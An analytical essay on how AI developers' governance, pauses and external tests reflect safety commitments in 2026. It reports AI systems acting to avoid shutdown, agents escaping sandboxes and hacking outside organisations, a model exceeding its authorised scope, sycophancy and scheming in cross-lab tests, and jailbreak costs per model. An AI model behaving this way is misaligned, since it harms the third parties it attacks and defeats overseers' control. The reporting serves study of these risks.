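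The trust's independence was also open to question. Anthropic's executives chose the first trustees, and Fortune (2026) reports that a supermajority of investors could abolish the trust. That power weakens the trust's ability to defy investors, although they might hesitate to use it if doing so would drive away staff and customers. The Fortune article nevertheless cites a paper's assessment that Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's.

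### What the share offering changed

Under the new arrangement described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders share control of a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, which now has seven seats.

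The trust's majority is less secure than it sounds. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three directors directly and nominates a fourth, who could break a tie. But appointing or removing this fourth director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei will sit on it, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The founders could therefore keep out anyone they expect to vote against them. But they couldn't install an ally on their own, because the trust has to nominate the director. They would also find it hard to remove a director who proved more independent than they expected.

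Suppose the trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release. They have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade or replace their three directors, who would then need a fourth vote before the board could order Dario Amodei to wait, or dismiss him. The model could easily be released before all this was done. It also isn't clear that the board would have a say before a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

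If the trust tried to stop a release, the founders could abolish it. NPR reports that this now requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute about whether to delay a model for more tests. Employees hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so many would lose money if a delay lowered the share price.

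The employees' special votes partly reduce this conflict of interest. According to Zvi, these votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, so those who have promised to give away the most will have the most influence. But the charities would also receive less if the share price fell, so an employee who wanted to fund malaria research could sincerely oppose a delay.

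The new rule gives the trust more protection from outside investors, because a single founder can now save it, but little protection from the founders if all seven agree. The rule makes sense if the main danger is that Wall Street will corrupt a well-meaning company. It helps much less if, as Coxon argued when he resigned, the founders believe they have to get to superintelligence first.

International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if the group controlling the founders' special share includes fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share and the employees' special votes disappear. The trust would then matter much more. Zvi sees it as a good body for corporate governance but doubts that it is suited to AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health. The board's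 safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They may be good at judging evidence and managing risk, but they would have to rely on Anthropic's researchers to tell them whether a model was deceiving its testers.

Outsiders can't fully judge the trust because they haven't seen all its rules. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported in October that the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. Anthropic plans to publish a public benefit report every year, and the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. If the trustees ever use this commentary to criticise a release, that will be better evidence of their independence than the share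 structure.

### What the law and the prospectus require

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. This legally protects them if they delay a model at shareholders' expense. An ordinary company's directors can find it harder to put the public first. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's generous offer even if they thought he would run the company badly.

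The duty permits caution but hardly compels it, because Anthropic has wide discretion over how to measure its benefit to society. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and under Delaware law they need 2% of a listed company's shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A wealthy campaigner could afford $2 million of shares but would probably lose, because courts generally accept the balance directors strike if they are informed and have no personal stake in the decision. Even so, the duty gives shareholders more than Google's got in 2004, when the company's prospectus included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", which had no legal force.

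In its prospectus, Anthropic repeatedly warns investors that safety may cost them money. It says it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose, according to NDTV Profit, and that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict even with investors' long-term interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. These warnings make it harder for shareholders to complain if Anthropic holds back a model, which removes one excuse for releasing it, but they don't commit the company to any delay.

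Anthropic also openly tells investors how it could lose control of its models. NPR reports that the company says it can't assure them that its safeguards will be adequate, that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict, or that nobody will get round its limits. According to International Business Times, it adds that some models have acted to avoid being shut down, and that a catastrophe could cause more damage than any insurer would cover. If any of this happens, Anthropic can say that it warned its investors, but the warnings don't oblige it to do anything for the people harmed in a catastrophe, most of whom would not be investors.

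### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's non-profit foundation has clearer powers than Anthropic's trust. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the foundation kept a 26% stake and the right to appoint and remove every director. Stokel-Walker reports that an agreement with California's attorney general gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic's trust has no such power. Because the agreement is with a state official, OpenAI can't rewrite it alone the way it can rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

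OpenAI might still persuade officials to change the agreement. A critic told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked for a weaker one, should the structure make it hard to sell its shares at a good price.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they would often be overruling themselves. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for people in that position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, can attend meetings of the business's board but not vote. An ideal body would be as far removed from the company's financial interests as Anthropic's trustees are and as close to the decision as OpenAI's committee is.

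### Whether anyone has overruled management

OpenAI's old board is the only oversight body at a leading developer that has visibly overruled management. It dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. An independent review later found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted him rather than because of a dispute about AI safety. Most of the directors who had removed him left when he returned, a precedent that could make Anthropic's trustees more reluctant to overrule management.

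Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee has publicly forced management to hold back a model. Both may still have influence, because managers may not propose a release they expect to be vetoed, and private objections can work. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between Anthropic's trust and its founders had helped the company hold back Mythos for several months while it thought it was in the lead. This example doesn't show whether the trust would prevail if it and the founders disagreed.

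The other developers have nothing comparable. Google set up an outside council on AI ethics in 2019 and dissolved it in less than two weeks after protests about its members. DeepMind spent years asking for a legal structure that would give it more independence from Google, and Google ended the talks in 2021. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted activist shareholders on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over the issue.

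xAI started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose own share offering concentrated power in Musk's hands. In China, the regulator can stop a company from offering a service, which makes it a stronger outside check than any American trustee, but only for the dangers it chooses to regulate.

### Bad faith or unworkable promises

Developers that have weakened their pledges may never have meant to keep them, or they may have made them sincerely and revised them after finding that one company couldn't keep them alone without falling behind. Both explanations predict that a company will drop a burdensome pledge when its rivals catch up, so a dropped pledge is weak evidence for either.

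Suppose that 70% of sincere developers and 90% of cynical ones would weaken a stopping pledge under competition. If someone thinks a developer is equally likely to be either, seeing it weaken the pledge raises the probability that it is cynical from 50% to only 56%. How the developer makes the change is more informative. If 10% of sincere developers and 40% of cynical ones would delete a promise without announcing it, a quiet deletion raises the probability from 50% to 80%. But fast-growing companies also make honest mistakes with paperwork, so perhaps 25% of sincere developers would delete a promise this way, which would lower the 80% to about 62%.

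Anthropic's record on this test is mixed. It announced and defended the major rewrite of February 2026, but didn't announce some earlier deletions. The timing of the May 2025 change also looks bad, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before having to meet it. A charitable explanation is that companies discover which requirements are unrealistic only when they try to apply them. If so, Anthropic could have said which requirement it couldn't meet, how much more dangerous this made the model, and when it expected to catch up.

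A company's reason for weakening a pledge should also justify the extent of the change. A company that can't pause alone because of competition can still promise to pause if its rivals do, so it should replace an unconditional pledge with a precise conditional one. Anthropic and OpenAI replaced their pledges with conditional rules, although each decides for itself whether the conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute says Google DeepMind and Meta have dropped the pledge altogether, which competition doesn't justify.

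Competition is also a weak explanation for why the promises proved unworkable, because it was already intense when the companies made them. Anthropic published its first policy six months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and its founders had been worrying about a race for years. If they believed in 2023 that a company could responsibly pause alone, they should be able to say what they have learned since. The slow progress of regulation is a better explanation, since Anthropic had hoped that regulation would replace voluntary promises. The difficulty of testing for dangerous abilities is also a better explanation, because it became obvious only with more capable models.

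Internal records from before each change would be the best evidence. They would support Anthropic's account if they showed that staff spent months trying to meet the old standard and asked rivals to adopt it, and would support the critics if they showed that executives already treated the policy mainly as a way to reassure people. Some people who know the leadership's thinking have said that the letter of the policy has little influence on the leadership's decisions, but they spoke anonymously. Embedded evaluators or a lawsuit could uncover such records.

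Amodei's promise at the Nasdaq is a good future test because it is recent and unconditional. If he means it, Anthropic should be willing to write it into the Responsible Scaling Policy, remove the condition about having a lead, and give the trust or an outside evaluator the power to decide when a model is safe enough.

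## What developers have given up for safety

Eleven days after promising at the Nasdaq to take as long as necessary over new models, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next one. By then, OpenAI had paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Most of these decisions also made business sense, and several came only after a model had broken into somebody else's computers.

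### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause came after the July attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it does well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped this work for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

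The second pause was much broader. In late September, OpenAI said it would stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of those models with software tools. Reports differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got round internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Another pause so soon suggests that OpenAI hadn't fixed the problem in August, although better monitoring may simply have caught more incidents.

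OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Outsiders can't easily check this, because customers pay for models that already exist, so a training pause reduces revenue only later, and only if the next model arrives late.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. A company whose agents break into other firms' systems can expect lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, and OpenAI hopes to go public. A developer that cared nothing for safety would probably have paused something too, but it could have stopped only the affected training run. OpenAI also stopped the others.

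OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI made the decision on 28 September, after its own researchers had raised concerns. According to Reuters, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted on its test results before customers had the model, as a safety framework is supposed to ensure.

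However, the sacrifice was smaller than it might have been. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell. Businesses also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, such as one that changes three databases when asked to tidy up one, whether or not they consider that a safety failure.

### Mythos, training environments and Muse

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, although no public disaster had preceded the decision. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic thought that general release would help attackers before defenders had time to fix their systems. Anthropic gave access to about a dozen partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and offered them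 up to $100 million in usage credits.

Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for several months. The delay would prevent a good deal of harm if the partners could repair 500 serious flaws before criminals got a comparable model, but much less if they found the flaws and then took a year to install the repairs.

Still, Anthropic had other reasons to limit access. A very large model takes a lot of computing power to run, and rivals can copy some of its abilities by training on its answers. The partners were also the kind of customers Anthropic most wants, and in its announcement Anthropic told them that its model was too powerful for ordinary sale. These motives don't disprove the security argument, but they make it harder to say what Anthropic would have done if caution had been its only reason to wait. Anthropic also thought it was in the lead at the time.

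Anthropic's pause in August was more like OpenAI's. After disclosing that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests, Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated workplaces and computer systems in which a model practises. The pause did not cover all training, and Anthropic had the same business motives for it as OpenAI, since any developer's business would suffer if it kept breaking into other companies.

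Meta's case is harder to judge. In mid-September, ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had said Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He gave this example while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to stress how careful Meta already was. Meta had disclosed in August that Muse had hacked another firm after a misconfigured test gave it internet access, but his remark doesn't establish that this caused the delay.

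Meta has also delayed models for other reasons. In 2025 it postponed its largest Llama 4 model, reportedly because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Without test results or a record of what changed during Muse's delay, outsiders can't tell whether Meta held back a finished product or needed the time anyway.

### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. Amodei still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

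The essay describes three delays, which are easy to confuse:

- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
- It limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

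Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes in full a passage in which the six weeks apply to pretraining. The release pause is in some ways the more direct precaution, because Anthropic had found that its filters weren't good enough. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

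#### The six weeks

Amodei says Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no incident prompted the delay. The company has already moved dozens of technical employees from building models to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

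If the two groups total 150 people, they make up nearly 3% of Anthropic's workforce, and probably a much larger share of the scarce staff who can train a frontier model. Much of their work will also protect shareholders, since stolen weights would let a competitor run Anthropic's most valuable product without paying to develop it.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may exceed what Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires, since the policy promises a delay only when Anthropic has a significant lead. But Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

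WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, if the company stopped completely for six weeks, the remaining 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate. The delay slows Anthropic compared with what it could have done, but not to its 2025 pace.

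A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay could be safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and been ready to use its computing power for later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter replied that staff would probably expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but a genuine pause can still come at a convenient time. To settle the question, an outsider would need to see Anthropic's earlier training schedule and what it did with the computing power in December.

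A third commenter thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about six weeks during the autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait that long without falling behind its closest rival. This fits the view that competition limits how careful a developer can be, but it also fits Anthropic's claim that it wants everyone to slow down.

#### What it cost shareholders

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Scripps News puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise added very roughly $200 billion. A developer that cared only about its share price would gladly have made such an announcement if it had expected that rise.

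Investors may not have been rewarding the delay, though. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei said that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. Investors could have concluded from this that Claude would win business from software companies. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) also mentions unconfirmed weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

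Retaining staff gave Anthropic another reason to act, separate from its investors. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic recruits many of its staff from the AI safety community, so a delay that persuaded them to stay could benefit the company more than six weeks of training.

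#### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model before using that model for research that would make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement, and to give researchers time to study the new model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the wait applies only to a model that "advances the frontier". Mynavi News reports that Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work during the wait, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

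How much work a developer loses by waiting depends on how much better the new model is at research. If it makes capability researchers 10% more productive than the old one, a two-week wait loses the developer 1.4 days of work, measured at the old speed. If it doubles their productivity, the developer loses 14 days. The restriction therefore matters most when a new model greatly speeds up AI research, which is the situation Amodei is worried about.

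Anthropic's wait before letting researchers use a new model would be no sacrifice if the company normally spent two weeks testing a model first. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days after a large jump in a model's abilities, and to let a qualified agency extend it. Anthropic's own wait is at most a quarter as long, and no outsider can extend it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

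In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. He gives the example of embedded evaluators, which he considers an excellent commitment, but says developers are not granting the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's access was still enough for it to publish an estimate that Anthropic's critics could use against the company.

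### OpenAI's two principles

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. Its first principle is that developers should limit how far a superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each capability threshold. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

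To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For n words to which the model had assigned probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

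A perplexity limit has serious weaknesses. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Models learn much of that skill through reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while making its agents much more dangerous, unless the other tests caught the improvement.

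So far, OpenAI has given up very little by making this proposal. It has decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, which could help competitors judge its progress, although outsiders can't verify figures that come from its internal code. Diario TI notes that the company doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea". Anthropic's six-week delay is more concrete, even on the least flattering interpretation.

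Neither company had publicly taken a further step by 3 December. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension while OpenAI trained at full speed would be a much greater sacrifice than the first six weeks.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic risked government business and political favour in its dispute with the Pentagon, but it was already working for the military when the dispute began. It had been putting Claude on classified American networks since 2024, partly through the defence contractor Palantir. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to Amodei, the military and intelligence agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

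In early 2026 the Pentagon began to insist that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses:

- Mass surveillance of people in the United States. Amodei argued that AI could assemble scattered and individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law hadn't caught up with this.
- Fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said that current models weren't reliable enough.

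The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. The Pentagon threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use a Korean War-era law to force it to cooperate. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other because they treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to do so. Hegseth announced the designation, which the American government normally uses against companies linked to foreign adversaries. He said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic argued that the law covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, so contractors could still use it for other work, such as their own accounting.

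#### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. It said the contract ruled out using its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it would run the models only from the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve its own staff with security clearances. The simplest criticisms of the agreement understate these protections.

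However, the wording was looser than Anthropic's proposed bans. The contract allowed all lawful uses, and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't prohibit every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. If lawyers approved such a weapon, OpenAI's contract might have allowed its model to be used in it, whereas Anthropic's terms would still have excluded Claude. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to the rules in force when it signed, so later changes to those rules couldn't weaken the contract's limits.

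A few days later, after criticism from users and staff, OpenAI added clearer language to the deal against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Altman admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal had looked opportunistic. The criticism may have improved OpenAI's terms, but it didn't stop the company from taking the work. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard of any lawful use, and Google reportedly did so in April.

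#### The courts

Anthropic sued in March, filing two cases because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation and Trump's order, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some lasting harm, but gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a war.

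Together, the rulings let Anthropic keep working with other agencies but kept it out of Pentagon contracts. Both applied only while the cases continued, so neither settled whether the designations were legal.

#### What the refusal cost

The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.2% of the revenue that Zvi reports for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a much larger threat than losing the contract, because companies with military contracts might have dropped Claude altogether. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026.

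Anthropic also gained customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Anthropic could hardly have counted on this when it refused, and it had good reason to expect retaliation. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence that it was willing to take risks for its principles than its eventual gains and losses suggest. By September, relations had recovered enough for Anthropic to sign a voluntary safety agreement with Trump.

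During the dispute, Amodei also said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The cutoff made it harder for Chinese rivals to learn from Claude and was popular in Washington, so it is weaker evidence of restraint than the refusal.

#### Critics and the war in Iran

Hao and Marcus reasonably object that Claude was already in military use, because by Amodei's own account Anthropic's contracts had never included the two uses he refused. The company risked a great deal to keep them out, but it didn't withdraw Claude from any existing military use.

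The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order. Newspapers reported that Claude was used there within a Palantir system that suggested targets and ranked them by importance. The reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and it's unclear from them how much Claude contributed to any particular strike or how carefully people checked its suggestions.

Anthropic's refusal probably did little to reduce total harm from military AI in the short term, because OpenAI was ready to take its place within hours. The dispute is mainly evidence of how Anthropic's leaders behave when a powerful customer threatens them.

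### Restraint before and after an incident

| Developer | Before any reported harm from the model or use in question | After an incident | Business reasons that also fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withheld Mythos Preview for several months; delayed pretraining by at least six weeks; refused two military uses | Paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Scarce computing power, protection from copying, reputation with staff and customers |
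| OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests | Paused some training for two weeks in August; began a broader, open-ended pause in September | Legal risk, customers' trust, a planned share sale |
| Meta | No clear case | Delayed a Muse model, but the length and trigger are unclear | Legal risk, or a model that wasn't ready |
| Google | Held back its LaMDA chatbot before ChatGPT; no comparable public case in 2026 | No public pause | Protecting its reputation and its search business |
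| xAI | No public case | Restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026 | Pressure from regulators and app stores |
| Chinese developers | No public case | No public case | |

A company that acts before an incident gives something up while it can still hope that nothing will go wrong, whereas after an incident, stopping may be the easiest way to calm customers and regulators. Anthropic has the most cases of acting before an incident, and of these, its refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the hardest to explain by commercial motives. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also came before an incident, but both of its training pauses came after its agents had escaped control.

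Anthropic delayed pretraining and OpenAI shelved its model after a summer in which both companies' agents had broken into real systems. A year earlier, either company might have gone ahead with the same test results. If so, the decisions still reflect a useful change in behaviour, but one that owes more to experience than to any lasting difference between the companies.

Google had a similar incident. KTVU reports that, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, the company disclosed in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. Google hasn't publicly announced a halt to training in response. It may have tightened its tests privately, but outsiders can't give it credit for that. Its best example of giving something up for safety is keeping LaMDA from the public in 2021 and 2022, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. It then released a chatbot based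 on LaMDA within months of ChatGPT's success.

xAI's nearest example came after people had used Grok to make sexual images of women and children. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which restricted access but also gave people a reason to subscribe. It later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, by which time regulators in several countries had objected. There is no public case in which xAI delayed a frontier model because its safeguards weren't ready.

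DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai haven't publicly delayed a model over catastrophic risks either. Their models are usually some months behind the American frontier, so they have had less occasion to. A Chinese regulator could also have delayed one of their releases without the public hearing about it. But all three publish the weights of leading models, so they can't withdraw those models if they later turn out to be dangerous.

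## What independent tests and incidents show

A developer can delay its next model by six weeks while still selling one that helps criminals. Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring harm, and outsiders now run many of these tests. Some have found very large gaps between developers, but the ranking depends on the kind of attack, with Anthropic ahead on some and OpenAI on others.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

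In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and published the results on the same day in August. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models for the exercise, so the tests measured how the models tended to behave rather than what people could have got out of ChatGPT or the Claude app.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise, which compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A version of Claude without the usual refusals played the user in about 1,000 simulated conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude also scored the conversations, normally without being told which model it was scoring.

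OpenAI's o3 did about as well as the Claude models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users plan terrorist attacks or make drugs, often after a simple request. Opus 4 did some of the same but resisted more, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. The worst form, encouraging people who seemed delusional, was especially common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Bowman and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about o4-mini. They rate it level with Claude or better in their summary, but worse on many measures, including misuse, in their detailed findings.

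In the other half, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming.

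Both companies published results favorable to a competitor, which makes the findings more believable. But the findings are mostly about models rather than company practices. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o were developed under the same safety framework, yet they differed from each other more than o3 differed from Sonnet 4. OpenAI's explanation is that models trained to reason before answering tend to behave better. If so, a customer in 2025 could have predicted a model's behavior better from whether it was trained to reason than from its maker's reputation.

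The tests also favoured one side or the other in ways that are hard to correct for. Bowman and colleagues used software they had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI replayed some multi-turn attacks that people had discovered by probing OpenAI's own models. Suppose testers find 100 attacks that work on one model and replay them on a second model that is equally weak overall but vulnerable to only half of those attacks. The first model fails 100 times and the second 50, although they are equally safe. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons.

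OpenAI and Anthropic have found it difficult to repeat their joint safety tests. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. More than a year later, the two companies were still negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. The agreement would not cover unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face.

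### What it costs to break a model's safeguards

The best comparison of safeguards against misuse comes from FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley. In July 2026 it ran the same attacks on four leading models under identical conditions. It called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or hacking, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

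| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58, or $24 for hacking alone |

This is strong evidence of a substantive difference, because every developer faced the same attacks and none graded its own results. The difference seems to come from effort rather than ability, because FAR.AI says that each weakness it found has a known defence, which other developers use in their products.

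The results fit xAI's failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but Google DeepMind came third in that index, not far behind OpenAI. Google DeepMind does good research and has a respectable policy, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's filters were evidently weaker than its rivals'.

FAR.AI doesn't claim that the two strongest models are secure. It held back some attacks, and its figures assume a low-effort attacker. An expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models, and a criminal gang could afford considerably more than $14,000.

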